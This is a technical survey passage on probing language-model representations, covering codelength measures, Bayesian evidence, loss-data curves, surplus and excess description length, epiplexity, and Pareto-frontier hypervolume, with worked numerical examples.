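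Ranking ELMo's two contextual layers on the real task is a harder test, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. ELMo1 had a shorter codelength and higher accuracy than ELMo2 with every probe, but the accuracies were so close that changing the random seed could reverse their order. With one seed, ELMo1 scored 97.48% and ELMo2 scored 97.31%. With another, ELMo1 scored 97.38% and ELMo2 scored 97.48%. The codelengths of the two layers stayed well apart over five seeds.

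These experiments show that codelength is robust to the width and depth of an MLP, at least for real labels. On the control task, the longest online code was 59% longer than the shortest, so the size of the gap between real and random labels still depends on the probe. The experiments also did not test whether codelength is robust to the choices that define the codes, which were the same for all ten probes.

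For the variational code, the main such choice is the prior. In the earlier example, a weight of 1 ± 0.5 took 1.2 bits under a prior with standard deviation 1. Under a prior with standard deviation 10, it takes 3.6 bits, although the probe and its predictions are the same. The code length also depends on the family of distributions from which training picks β. Voita and Titov suspect that an unsuitable variational method explains why earlier work on image classifiers found variational codes far longer than online ones.

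The online code depends on the learning algorithm instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a high learning rate may produce a better final model but worse predictions during training, and so a longer code. The code length also depends on the order of the examples, though shuffling them at random leaves its expected value unchanged.

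The block schedule also affects the description length. Voita and Titov's first block held 0.1% of the labels and took about 5 kbits to encode. A first block of 1% would take 51 kbits, more than half of the 96 kbits they report for all of ELMo1's real labels.

The protocol can also leave some information out of the codelength. Voita and Titov's standard probes used the loss on 40,117 development words to decide when to lower the learning rate and when to stop. If the probes for the online code did the same, the receiver would need those labels to reproduce the training, and a uniform code for them would take 215 kbits. Counting them would add the same amount to every layer's codelength, so the ranking would not change, but omitting them would make the absolute codelengths too short.

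Some researchers search for the settings that give the shortest code. Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, ran 100 trials with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay, dropout and details of the online training. This is legitimate, since a sender who tries 100 settings can announce the best one in less than 7 bits. It is arguably better than using defaults, because any codelength is only an upper bound on the shortest possible one, and the default settings may give a codelength further from that minimum for one representation than for another. A search is probably unnecessary when the difference in codelength is large, but it is needed when the difference is a few per cent.

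### Bayesian evidence as a score

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, build the search into the definition of the score. They treat a representation and a probe as one model and compute its evidence, the probability that it gave to the observed labels before training. For a probe with prior α over its weights, this is

p(y | x) = ∫ p_θ(y | x) α(θ) dθ,

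where x and y now stand for all the representations and all the labels. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because none of its weight settings fits them. A probe that is too flexible also gives them a low probability, because it spreads its bets over many other labellings. If it gave all Kⁿ possible labellings the same probability, the evidence would be K⁻ⁿ, which is no better than the uniform code.

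The link with codelength is exact. Bayes' rule says that p_θ(y | x) α(θ) equals p(y | x) times the posterior, the distribution over weights given the labels. Substituting this into the variational codelength gives

L_var = −log₂ p(y | x) + KL(β ‖ posterior).

The variational code is therefore never shorter than −log₂ of the evidence, and the two are equal when β is the posterior. The evidence is also an online codelength, because the chain rule of probability gives

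−log₂ p(y | x) = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x).

Each term is the code length of one label when the sender predicts it by averaging the predictions of all possible weights, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability given the labels already sent. This is an ideal online code with blocks of one label. Its total length depends on the prior but not on the order of the labels.

Immer and colleagues score a representation by the highest evidence that any probe in a large set achieves. Their set contained linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. Each probe had adjustable weight decay, which sets the width of a normal prior on its weights. Because this width is adjustable, rescaling the vectors doesn't change the highest evidence a linear probe without bias terms can achieve. If all the vectors become ten times as long, the best prior becomes ten times as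 narrow.

They computed scores for 28 tasks, including parts of speech, tense, number, case and dependency-arc labelling, in up to six languages. Vectors drawn at random for each token never beat pretrained ones. The best probe for the random vectors was always linear, apparently because it only had to predict the most common label. For the other representations, the best probe on word-level tasks usually had a hidden layer, which is a reason not to choose linear probes by default.

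BERT was better than fastText at dependency-arc labelling in every language and at case in every language except Turkish, but fastText was better at tense and at every word-level task in Turkish. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had to treat a similar result for Turkish as a failure of the probe, since they were estimating mutual information. Immer and colleagues can accept their result because evidence also reflects how hard a rule is to find.

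Linear probes could also overfit. On German part-of-speech labelling with BERT, weak weight decay widened the gap between training and test loss and lowered the evidence. In another experiment, Immer and colleagues gave each weight of a linear probe its own regularisation strength and chose these strengths by maximising the evidence. For each representation, this pushed one group of weights almost to zero.

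The coding interpretation is weaker in that experiment. Specifying one of three architectures and a strength of weight decay takes a few bits, but specifying a separate strength for each weight could take as many bits as the weights themselves, and the evidence does not include those bits. The evidence for neural probes is also approximate, since the integral has no closed form. An approximate evidence can be too high or too low, whereas the variational and online codelengths are the lengths of messages that someone could in principle send.

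### What the model cost measures

It is not obvious that the model component of the online code length describes the probe, because it is the difference in length between two label codes, and the message encodes only labels, not weights. The intuitive argument that it does is that the receiver can train the final probe once he has the labels, so the message must have contained the probe.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that it does in a limited sense. They call the difference the prequential regret, R. Write X for the inputs, Y for the training labels and θ for the final weights. Let Q_θ(Y | X) be the probability that the final model gives to the labels, and Q_on(Y | X) the probability implied by the online code, so that R = log₂(Q_θ / Q_on). Now imagine repeating the training on the same inputs with new labels from the true distribution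 P. This produces a distribution T over labels and final weights together. The theorem requires that

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

The right-hand side is the probability that the labels were Y, given that training ended at θ. Under this condition, the average regret satisfies

E[R] ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y) + E[KL(P ‖ Q_on)].

The proof starts by replacing Q_θ with T(Y | X, θ), which, by the condition, can only make the regret smaller. By Bayes' rule, T(Y | X, θ) / P(Y | X) equals T(θ | X, Y) / T(θ | X), and the logarithm of this ratio averages to the difference between the two entropies. The remaining factor, P / Q_on, gives the KL divergence.

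When training is deterministic, the inputs and labels determine the weights, so H(θ | X, Y) is zero. H(θ | X) is then the average number of bits needed to send the final weights with the best possible code for this training procedure and these inputs. When training is random, the subtracted term, H(θ | X, Y), corresponds to the bits the receiver gets back, as in the variational code.

Model cost is thus an upper limit on the length of a description, not an estimate of it. The KL term measures how far the online code's predictions are from the truth, so a learning algorithm that starts badly raises the model cost even if the final probe is simple. A representation with a model cost of 60 kbits does not necessarily need a more complex probe than one with a model cost of 40. The description in the theorem also relies on T, which nobody can compute, so it differs from the cost of the weights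 under a prior in the variational code.

The condition can fail in two ways. If the model underfits, Q_θ is too small. If it memorises the labels so thoroughly that they can be recovered from its weights, T(Y | X, θ) approaches 1, and Q_θ can match it only if the training loss is almost zero. Probes on control tasks seem likely to fail in the second way, since they can only memorise labels, and they have the longest model codelengths. The total online codelength is safer to interpret. On average it is at least the entropy of the labels, and the weights cannot contain more information about the labels than that. So the total is an upper bound on the average description length in the theorem, even when the condition fails.

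Yang and colleagues could not check the condition directly, so they tested whether regret predicts the gap between training and test performance in 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. The correlations were above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and similarly strong on CIFAR-100. This makes regret a useful signal but does not confirm that it measures description length. Three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, which cannot bound a description length. Nobody has yet run the corresponding test on probes.

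Marty and colleagues provide some further support. They added the description length of a feature's model to the description length of the labels given that feature, and used the total to predict how much data an image classifier needs before it switches from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

Excess description length, a variant by Donoway and colleagues, separates memorising from learning something general. It subtracts the final model's loss on new examples from the code length, instead of its loss on the training labels. If each token's label is drawn at random from K equally likely classes, a model that memorises the labels has a training loss near zero, so subtracting that loss leaves nearly the whole code, about n log₂ K bits. The model's excess description length is about zero, because the labels of new tokens remain unpredictable.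 Hewitt and Liang's control tasks would still score above zero, because new tokens of the same word keep its label. Yang and colleagues object that a measure based on test data no longer describes the complexity of the trained model alone.

### Recent uses

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, used the variational code to follow language models through training. They studied 50 training runs, ten for each of five sizes of Pythia from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes with a sparsity-inducing prior for seven tasks, and divided each codelength by the one for the same model before training. This ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and settled after about 10,000 of the 143,000. Its final value on grammatical tasks was similar for all sizes. On tasks about meaning, such as recognising names, it was 5–10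 percentage points lower for the models with more than 100 million parameters.

Pagani and colleagues applied the online code to a small version of Chronos-Bolt, a model that forecasts time series. They gave it pure sine waves and trained probes to tell higher from lower frequencies in seven overlapping bands. Since raw codelength grows with the number of labels, they reported the fraction by which each probe shortened the uniform code. This fraction was close to 1 in the model's four decoder blocks but smaller at the output layer, especially at low frequencies, where accuracy fell to 86%. With random labels, the probes did not shorten the code, and some codes were longer than the uniform one because the probes made confident predictions about labels they could not predict.

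## Training-set size and the cost of learning

If a probe needs 400 labelled sentences to find a rule in one representation and 40,000 in another, the rule is harder to extract from the second, even if the probe ends up equally accurate on both. The online code accounts for the amount of data needed, but researchers can also measure it directly by varying the size of the training set.

A counting argument links the amount of data to complexity. Suppose a probe family contains |F| functions. Some of them may do well on the training examples by luck, and this becomes likelier as |F| grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, the function with the highest training accuracy is within g of the family's best true accuracy if the number of examples is

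n = 2 ln(2|F|/δ) / g².

The required training-set size grows with ln |F|, which is proportional to the number of bits needed to single out one function in the family F. A family whose functions take more bits to describe may therefore need more data.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, used this bound to plan the size of probing datasets. For a linear probe with one output on 4,096-dimensional vectors, g = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁸, they calculated about 40,000 examples. They counted 2³² × 4,097 functions, but 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)^4,097. The corrected bound is about 73 million examples. In their experiments, the sizes they recommended still gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two probing set-ups. The bound covers the worst case, so one has to train a probe on several amounts of data to find out how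 much it actually needs.

### Shrinking the probe's training set

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained recurrent networks with untrained ones a year before Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks. They trained networks on language modelling, translation and other tasks, froze them, and compared them with networks that had random weights. Their probes were MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, which they used for part-of-speech tagging and for supertagging, which gives each word one of 1,327 categories that describe how it combines with its neighbours.

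Roughly 50,000 labelled sentences were set aside for training and testing. Each probe was trained on the whole training portion, then on 10% and 1% of it. The table shows accuracy on the first layer of three networks. The autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input sentence, and the one shown is the best of several on the full data. The lookup baseline gives each word its most frequent label in the training data.

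| Task and network | All data | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, language model | 96.7% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Parts of speech, autoencoder | 93.1% | 90.3% | 82.3% |
| Parts of speech, random weights | 93.7% | 90.5% | 74.5% |
| Parts of speech, lookup | 89.9% | 88.6% | 81.8% |
| Supertags, language model | 93.0% | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Supertags, autoencoder | 84.5% | 78.9% | 68.7% |
| Supertags, random weights | 85.4% | 77.0% | 60.9% |
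| Supertags, lookup | 71.6% | 68.3% | 62.3% |

With all the training data, the random network was only 3 points behind the language model on parts of speech. With 1% of it, the random network was 20 points behind and did worse than the lookup.

Shrinking the training set also changed how some networks ranked. The random network was more accurate than the autoencoder with all the data but less accurate with 1%, and for supertags it was already less accurate with 10%. The ranking of layers within the random network changed too. With all the data, its first layer was more accurate on parts of speech than the word vectors below it (93.7% against 90.2%), but with 1% it was less accurate (74.5% against 79.1%).

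Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words together with their labels. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a hidden state, using about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the random networks did better than probes on any trained network. A probe on a random network therefore has the information it needs to memorise such combinations, although the test does not show that the part-of-speech probes did so. The result also suggests that the trained networks' advantage in part-of-speech tagging is unlikely to come merely from preserving more information about neighbouring words.

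### The loss-data curve

Cutting the training set to 10% or 1% is an arbitrary choice, and the reversals above show that the choice can matter. Whitney and colleagues therefore plotted loss across a range of training-set sizes. Let L(n) be a probe's average held-out loss over random training sets of n examples. The graph of L(n) against n is the loss-data curve, a kind of learning curve, and several measures can be read from it.

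| Measure | Formula | Place on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | L(n) | Height at n (a vertical slice) |
| Remaining uncertainty, for an ideal probe | Limit of L(n) as n grows | Height at the far right |
| Online codelength | L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n) | Area under the curve up to n |
| ε-sample complexity | Smallest n with L(n) ≤ ε | Where the curve reaches height ε (a horizontal slice) |
| Surplus description length | Σᵢ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i from 1 to infinity | Area below the curve and above height ε |

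Mutual information is the label's entropy minus the limit in the second row, if the probe can represent the true distribution and training finds it.

Whitney and colleagues proposed the last two measures. They argued that held-out loss and codelength both depend on the amount of training data, so the best representation may change when someone collects more. Codelength also grows without limit when the labels are partly unpredictable, because every new label adds at least its remaining entropy. The two new measures instead fix a target loss, ε, and measure what a probe needs to reach it. ε-sample complexity is the number of examples needed. Surplus description length is the extra code needed along the way, compared with a predictor that had loss ε from the start.

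To estimate either measure, an experimenter picks 10 to 20 training-set sizes, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and trains several probes at each size on random subsets of the data. For surplus description length, the experimenter uses the loss at each size as the estimate for the whole interval up to the next size, as in the block version of the online code. For ε-sample complexity, the experimenter finds the interval in which the loss drops below ε, divides it into smaller intervals and repeats the search there. If the loss is still above ε at the largest size, the result is only a lower bound.

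Both procedures assume that more data never makes the expected loss worse. Whitney and colleagues also proved an error bound for an idealised version that trains on every size from 1 to M, using K independent datasets and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of surplus description length is off by no more than

M √(ln(2M/δ) / 2K),

if the loss reaches ε before M. This offers little practical assurance. For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, eight datasets give a possible error of 814, and reducing it to 10 would take about 53,000 datasets.

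### A noisy copy of the label against the raw input

Whitney and colleagues illustrate the dependence on dataset size with a parity task, which is easy to work through with numbers. Each input x is a string of 50 random bits. A hidden string s, also 50 bits long, picks out some of the positions, and the label is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. Compare two representations:

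- a single bit, which is a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time;
- the raw input x.

With the noisy copy, a probe only has to learn to predict the label from the bit. It is then 90% accurate, and more data cannot improve that. Its loss is the entropy of a 10% error rate, 0.469 bits per label.

With the raw input, each labelled example is a linear equation, modulo 2, in the 50 unknown bits of s. An ideal learner solves these equations by Gaussian elimination. If it has seen r independent inputs, a new input is a combination of them with probability 2^(r−50). In that case the learner knows the label, and otherwise it has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore

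(1 + 2^(r−50)) / 2.

This is 51.6% for r = 45, 75% for r = 49 and 100% for r = 50. A learner needs about 52 random inputs on average to get 50 independent ones, and the chance that 60 are not enough is below one in a thousand. The noisy copy is better than the raw input until the learner can almost solve for s, and worse from then on.

Codelength starts to favor the raw input later. Given the raw input, a label adds one bit to the code if its input is independent of the earlier ones and nothing otherwise, so the labels can never take more than 50 bits in total. Given the noisy copy, each label takes about 0.469 bits, so the two totals are equal at about 107 labels. Between roughly 52 and 107 labels, the raw input gives perfect predictions but still has the longer code, because the code includes the bits used for the early guesses.

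### Reversals on digits and ELMo

The same happens with real data. Whitney and colleagues compared three representations of MNIST handwritten digits: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained to classify photographs, and eight numbers from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and generate digits. They then compared ELMo's three layers on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task.

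In the table, the smaller set has 60 digits or 461 words, and the larger one has 31,936 digits or 474,838 words. The last two columns use ε = 0.1. Losses and codelengths are in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits.

| Representation | Loss, smaller set | Codelength, smaller set | Loss, larger set | Codelength, larger set | ε-sample complexity | Surplus description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
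| Digits, photo network | 0.88 | 123 | 0.05 | 2,165 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Digits, pixels | 1.54 | 147 | 0.10 | 5,002 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| Digits, VAE | 0.70 | 94 | 0.13 | 4,898 | > 31,936 | > 1,705 |
| ELMo layer 0 | 0.75 | 885 | 0.17 | 92,403 | > 474,838 | > 40,883 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 0.74 | 1,009 | 0.08 | 52,649 | 237,967 | 2,765 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 0.87 | 1,018 | 0.09 | 65,469 | 474,838 | 7,070 |

With 60 training digits, the VAE had the lowest loss and the shortest codelength, but with 31,936 the photo network had both. For ELMo, layer 0 had the shortest codelength with 461 training words, and layer 1 did with 474,838.

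Whitney and colleagues write that the best representation by held-out loss also changes with training-set size in both experiments. But on ELMo, their figures show layer 1 ahead at both sizes, by just 0.01 at the smaller one, and only the other two layers change order.

Loss and codelength can also rank representations differently at a single training-set size. On the larger set of digits, the pixels had a lower loss than the VAE but a longer code, because the probe on the pixels did so badly when it had few training examples.

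On the smaller sets, no probe came near a loss of 0.1, so ε-sample complexity and surplus description length gave only lower bounds. This is an advantage over codelength, which gives a winner even when every probe is still poor. On the larger sets, the order of the VAE and the pixels is still open, because the VAE's surplus description length is known only to be above 1,705 and the pixels' is 1,837. At a loss of 0.13, the VAE's total grows by 0.03 with each further digit, so it would overtake the pixels' after about 4,400 more digits unless the loss fell.

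Reversals like these matter because probing datasets differ so much in size. Zhu and colleagues surveyed datasets ranging from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. Their planning method uses the difference between two probes in a small pilot study to calculate how much data would confirm that difference. If the probes' curves cross somewhere between the pilot's size and the larger study's, the larger study will show the opposite difference, however reliable the pilot was.

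### Choosing a target loss

Once the curve has reached ε, further data does not change either of the new measures. But someone has to choose ε, and on the parity task that choice changes the ranking. The noisy copy ranks higher at a target of 0.5 bits, which it reaches after a few examples, while the raw input needs about 50. If the target is 0.1 bits, the raw input ranks higher because the noisy copy never reaches it.

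Gradual curves behave in the same way. Take two invented representations with

L_A(n) = 0.20 + 8/(n + 10) and L_B(n) = 0.05 + 38/(n + 40).

A and B both start at a loss of 1. A's loss falls faster but can never get below 0.20, while B's can approach 0.05. The curves cross at n = 150, where both losses are 0.25. The table gives both measures for four targets, with surplus description length calculated as the area under a continuous curve.

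| Target ε | Examples needed, A | Examples needed, B | Surplus, A | Surplus, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 30 | 69 | 5.1 | 13.9 |
| 0.30 | 70 | 112 | 9.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.22 | 390 | 184 | 21.7 | 34.2 |
| 0.15 | Never | 340 | Infinite | 51.5 |

A needs fewer examples than B for any target above 0.25 and more for any target below it. Surplus description length favours A down to a target of about 0.203, so the two measures disagree at 0.22. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of ε, just as it depends on training-set size under the older measures. Held-out loss switches from A to B at 150 examples, and codelength switches at about 417.

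Setting a target loss is arguably a better choice because the target has a practical meaning. Someone building an object detector may know that 80% accuracy is enough and look for the representation that reaches it with the fewest labels. But a researcher who wants to know what a network represents usually has no particular accuracy to reach.

For research, Whitney and colleagues recommend training a large model on the raw data and using its validation loss as ε. This keeps the target above the irreducible uncertainty H(Y | X) of the labels Y given the inputs X, below which both measures are infinite. But that validation loss depends on the large model and how much data it had, so the measures still depend on dataset size through ε. If one curve lies below the other everywhere, the choice of ε doesn't change which ranks better. If the curves cross, it is safer to publish them, or results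 for several targets, than a single number.

### Choosing a learning algorithm

The curve also depends on the learning algorithm and its memory, so the same representation can look easy or practically impossible to learn from. In the parity task, Gaussian elimination needs about 52 examples, but a linear probe on the raw bits will never solve the task if s picks out more than one position. Gaussian elimination also has to store up to 50 equations of 51 bits each. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 proof by Raz that a learner needs exponentially many examples if its memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of input bits.

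Whitney and colleagues suggested combining several algorithms. Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) did this for codelength in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*, and tested it on image networks. They train several probes, from linear to deeper, and predict each label with a weighted mixture of them. The weights depend on how well each probe has predicted so far, and the method allows the best probe to change as more examples arrive, since a simple probe usually predicts best at first and a more flexible one later. An ordinary Bayesian mixture assumes that one probe is best throughout. It is slow to switch because the flexible probe must first make up for its poor early predictions.

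Switching adds little to the code. If the best probe changes m − 1 times among K candidates over N labels, the cost is at most about

m log₂ K + (m − 1) log₂(N/(m − 1)) bits.

For four probes, two changes and 50,000 labels, that is 35 bits. The result approximates the area under whichever curve is lowest at each point, so researchers don't have to choose one architecture beforehand. It still depends on the list of candidates, how they are trained and, like any codelength, the number of labels.

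Studies also differ in how they trace the curve. Whitney and colleagues trained new probes at every training-set size. To save computation, Li, Bornschein and Hutter kept updating the same probes as new labels arrived, mixing in older examples. Pagani and colleagues did the same when they computed codelengths for Chronos-Bolt. A probe updated this way may perform worse than one trained from scratch on the same data, which would lengthen the code.

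### Excess description length and epiplexity

Two papers from January 2026 also try to separate what a model learns from what remains unpredictable. Excess description length is the codelength of n training labels minus the final model's loss on n new examples, and it needs no target. Donoway and colleagues compare it with a version of surplus description length that subtracts n × L*, where L* is the lowest loss any model of the chosen kind can reach. The final model's loss cannot be lower than L*, so excess description length is never larger than surplus description length, and the two are equal if training finds the best model. An experimenter can compute excess description length from an ordinary training run and a test set, without knowing L* or having unlimited data, but it again depends on n.

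In the parity task, suppose the ideal learner has seen 60 examples and solved for s. With the raw input, the code is 50 bits long and the final loss is zero, so the excess is 50 bits, the length of s. With the noisy copy, the code is about 28 bits long, nearly all of it caused by the noise, and the excess is close to zero.

A representation that consists of a coin toss has an excess of zero, as random labels do. A low value can mean either that the rule was easy to learn or that the probe learned nothing, so anyone using the measure to compare representations would also have to report the final loss.

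Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced, limits computation instead. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, and find the program P that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the other term is the data's time-bounded entropy. A conditional version, for labels Y given inputs X, uses programs that predict Y from X. For a long list of parity labels, the best program given x contains s, so the labels' epiplexity is about 50 bits plus a small constant. If the program is given the noisy copy instead, it can be very short, and nearly all of the total is entropy.

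Finzi and colleagues demonstrated the difference between entropy and epiplexity with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change by a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict a row's state after 48 steps, given its starting state. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted the result almost perfectly, so both entropy and epiplexity were low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

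Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, the same formula that Voita and Titov used for the model component of a probe's code length. They then search for the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within the compute budget.

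This estimate is heuristic because it is the difference between two upper bounds and so need not be an upper bound itself. A more rigorous method trains a student model on text generated by a teacher model and adds up the KL divergence between them at each step, which typically took 2 to 10 times as long. The heuristic estimates were usually several times larger but tended to rank datasets similarly.

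| Measure | Fixed in advance | Loss subtracted from the code | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus description length | Target loss ε | ε | Comparing representations; lower is better |
| Excess description length | Number of examples | Final model's loss on new examples | Measuring what fine-tuning teaches a model |
| Epiplexity, simpler estimate | Compute budget | Final model's loss on the training data | Choosing training data; higher is better |

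The preferences in the last column are opposite because a good representation leaves the probe little to learn, while a model can learn a lot from good training data.

Neither of the 2026 measures seems to have been used to compare probes yet. In the closest work, *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, Li (2026) tests whether a score inspired by epiplexity predicts which pretraining data will give the more accurate probe. Li trained small transformers on two artificial datasets. Dataset A had highly regular background text, but only 10% of its sequences contained the pattern the probe would later need. Dataset B had a simpler background, and 95% of its sequences contained the pattern. The score ranked A higher with all three random seeds. But on test sequences with an altered background, the probe was more accurate on the network trained on B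 for two of the three seeds.

Li's score is essentially the negative of the model's lowest validation loss. This is closer to time-bounded entropy than to epiplexity, which depends on the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. The reversal is therefore not direct evidence against epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity does not indicate whether the structure a model has learned will be relevant to a particular task. In Li's experiment, the score also describes the network's training data and does not take the probe's complexity into account.

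## How a Pareto frontier and its hypervolume are computed

Codelength combines a probe's fit and complexity in one number, while a Pareto frontier keeps them separate. Each trained probe is a point on a plot with complexity on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. The frontier consists of the probes that offer the best trade-offs between the two.

Two invented representations, A and B, illustrate each step. On A, a probe of complexity 10 has an accuracy of 0.80, and more complex probes do no better. On B, a probe of complexity 10 has an accuracy of 0.60, one of complexity 50 reaches 0.95, and no probe of complexity between 10 and 50 does better than 0.60.

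### Domination

One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and no more complex, and strictly better on at least one of the two. A probe is Pareto-optimal if no available probe dominates it. These definitions come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2026) states them for any number of goals.

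On A, the probe of complexity 10 dominates every more complex probe with an accuracy of 0.80. On B, neither probe dominates the other, so both are on the frontier. If we pool the probes from both representations, A's simple probe dominates B's simple probe, because it is just as simple and more accurate. The pooled frontier consists of A's probe at complexity 10 and B's at 50.

Auger and colleagues also define a weaker property. A solution is weakly Pareto-optimal if no rival is strictly better on every goal. *Pareto Probing*, by Pimentel and colleagues, uses this weaker condition as its definition of Pareto optimality. Under it, B's simple probe stays on the pooled frontier, since A's is more accurate but equally complex. Such ties are common when complexity is a whole number, as with rank. The paper's introduction is less precise, describing Pareto-optimal probes as both simpler and more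 accurate than all others. At most one probe could meet that description, and none does when the most accurate probe is not also the simplest. These differences in wording do not affect a curve that shows only the highest accuracy available at each complexity.

One frontier can also dominate another. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) defines one set of points as dominating another if, for every point in the second set, some point in the first is at least as good on every goal, and the reverse is not true. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because no probe on A reaches 0.95 accuracy and no probe on B reaches 0.80 accuracy at complexity 10. Their frontiers cross, so the choice between them depends on how much complexity is acceptable.

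### From trained probes to a frontier

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a probe family and a complexity measure, and use the same ones for every representation.
2. Sweep the setting that controls complexity, such as the rank limit, the weight of a penalty or the hidden width.
3. Train several probes at each setting, with different random seeds.
4. Measure each probe's complexity and its accuracy on held-out words.
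5. Go through the probes from simplest to most complex, taking the most accurate first where complexities tie. Keep a probe only if it is more accurate than all the probes already kept.
6. Choose a maximum complexity, the cap, and compute the area under the frontier up to it.

Pimentel and colleagues matched each of their nuclear-norm sweeps with a second sweep of 50 linear probes that limited rank instead.

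A sweep can miss parts of the frontier. Training with a penalty minimises a weighted sum of loss and complexity. Auger and colleagues cite a theorem that minimising such sums can reach every weakly Pareto-optimal solution if the set of achievable results, together with everything worse than them, is convex. Linear probes meet this condition for training loss and norm, because both are convex functions of the weights. The condition generally fails for MLPs and for accuracy, which changes in jumps. Even where the theorem applies, Auger and colleagues show with a pair of quadratic functions that evenly spaced penalty weights can produce unevenly spaced points. It is worth training more probes inside any wide gap the first sweep leaves.

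The result is a finite set of points, so there is also a choice about what to draw between them. The cautious choice is a staircase:

F(c) = the highest accuracy of any kept probe with complexity c or less.

For B, F(c) is 0.60 from complexity 10 up to 50 and 0.95 from 50 on. A straight line between the two points would give B an accuracy of 0.775 at complexity 30, which no probe achieved.

A probe of complexity zero has the same accuracy on every representation, so it adds the same area below complexity 10 to both A and B. The calculations below leave it out.

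### The area under the frontier

The Pareto hypervolume of a frontier is the area under it up to the cap. If the kept probes have complexities c₁ < c₂ < … < c_k and accuracies a₁, …, a_k, the area up to cap C is a sum of rectangles:

a₁(c₂ − c₁) + a₂(c₃ − c₂) + … + a_k(C − c_k).

The hypervolume measures the region that a set of points dominates, out to a chosen reference point. For probes, this point is usually at the complexity cap and zero accuracy. The name comes from problems with more than two goals, where the region has a volume.

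Rank cannot exceed the number of labels, and accuracy on shuffled labels cannot exceed 1, but the nuclear norm has no upper limit, so without a cap the area would be infinite. Pimentel and colleagues capped the norm at 400 for part-of-speech and dependency-arc labelling. They also divided the areas for norm and rank by the maximum complexity, C, which puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is the expected accuracy of the best probe within a complexity limit drawn at random between 0 and C.

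With a cap of 60, A's area is 0.80 × 50 = 40, and B's is 0.60 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 33.5. Dividing by 60 gives 0.667 for A and 0.558 for B. With a cap of 200, the areas are 152 for A and 166.5 for B, so B's is larger. The table also shows two other ways of computing the area from the same probes.

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase, cap 60 | 0.667 | 0.558 | A |
| Staircase, cap 200 | 0.760 | 0.833 | B |
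| Staircase, log₁₀ axis from 1 to 200 | 0.452 | 0.431 | A |
| Straight lines between points, cap 60 | 0.667 | 0.675 | B |

On the ordinary axis, A scores higher with any cap below about 103, and B does with any cap above that. As the cap grows, the scores approach each representation's best accuracy, 0.80 for A and 0.95 for B. A very large cap therefore ranks the representations by best accuracy, the criterion that the frontier was meant to replace. A cap just above 10 compares only the simplest probes.

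### Stretching the axes

The logarithmic axis reverses the result at cap 200 because it changes how much each range of complexity counts. B leads from 50 to 200, which is 75% of the ordinary axis but 26% of the logarithmic axis from 1 to 200. A leads from 10 to 50, which is 20% of the ordinary axis and 30% of the logarithmic one. B still wins on a logarithmic axis if the cap is above about 427.

The right scale for the complexity axis isn't obvious. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the number of directions a probe can use, while going from 101 to 102 barely changes it, but a linear axis gives both steps the same weight. Parameter counts range over several orders of magnitude, so on a linear axis the largest probes account for nearly all of the area.

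Domination does not depend on this choice. Auger and colleagues prove that the set of Pareto-optimal solutions stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the objectives, because such a transformation preserves which of two values is larger, and domination depends only on that. Taking the logarithm or square of complexity therefore moves the points on the plot but leaves the same probes on the frontier.

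Changing the unit of an axis does not change how frontiers rank by hypervolume. For example, counting both the weights and the cap in thousands divides every area by a thousand, which preserves their order. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the hypervolume as independent of scaling, but this holds only for such changes of unit. Non-linear transformations can change the order, and *Joint Entropy Search for Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2022) gives an example with two frontiers.

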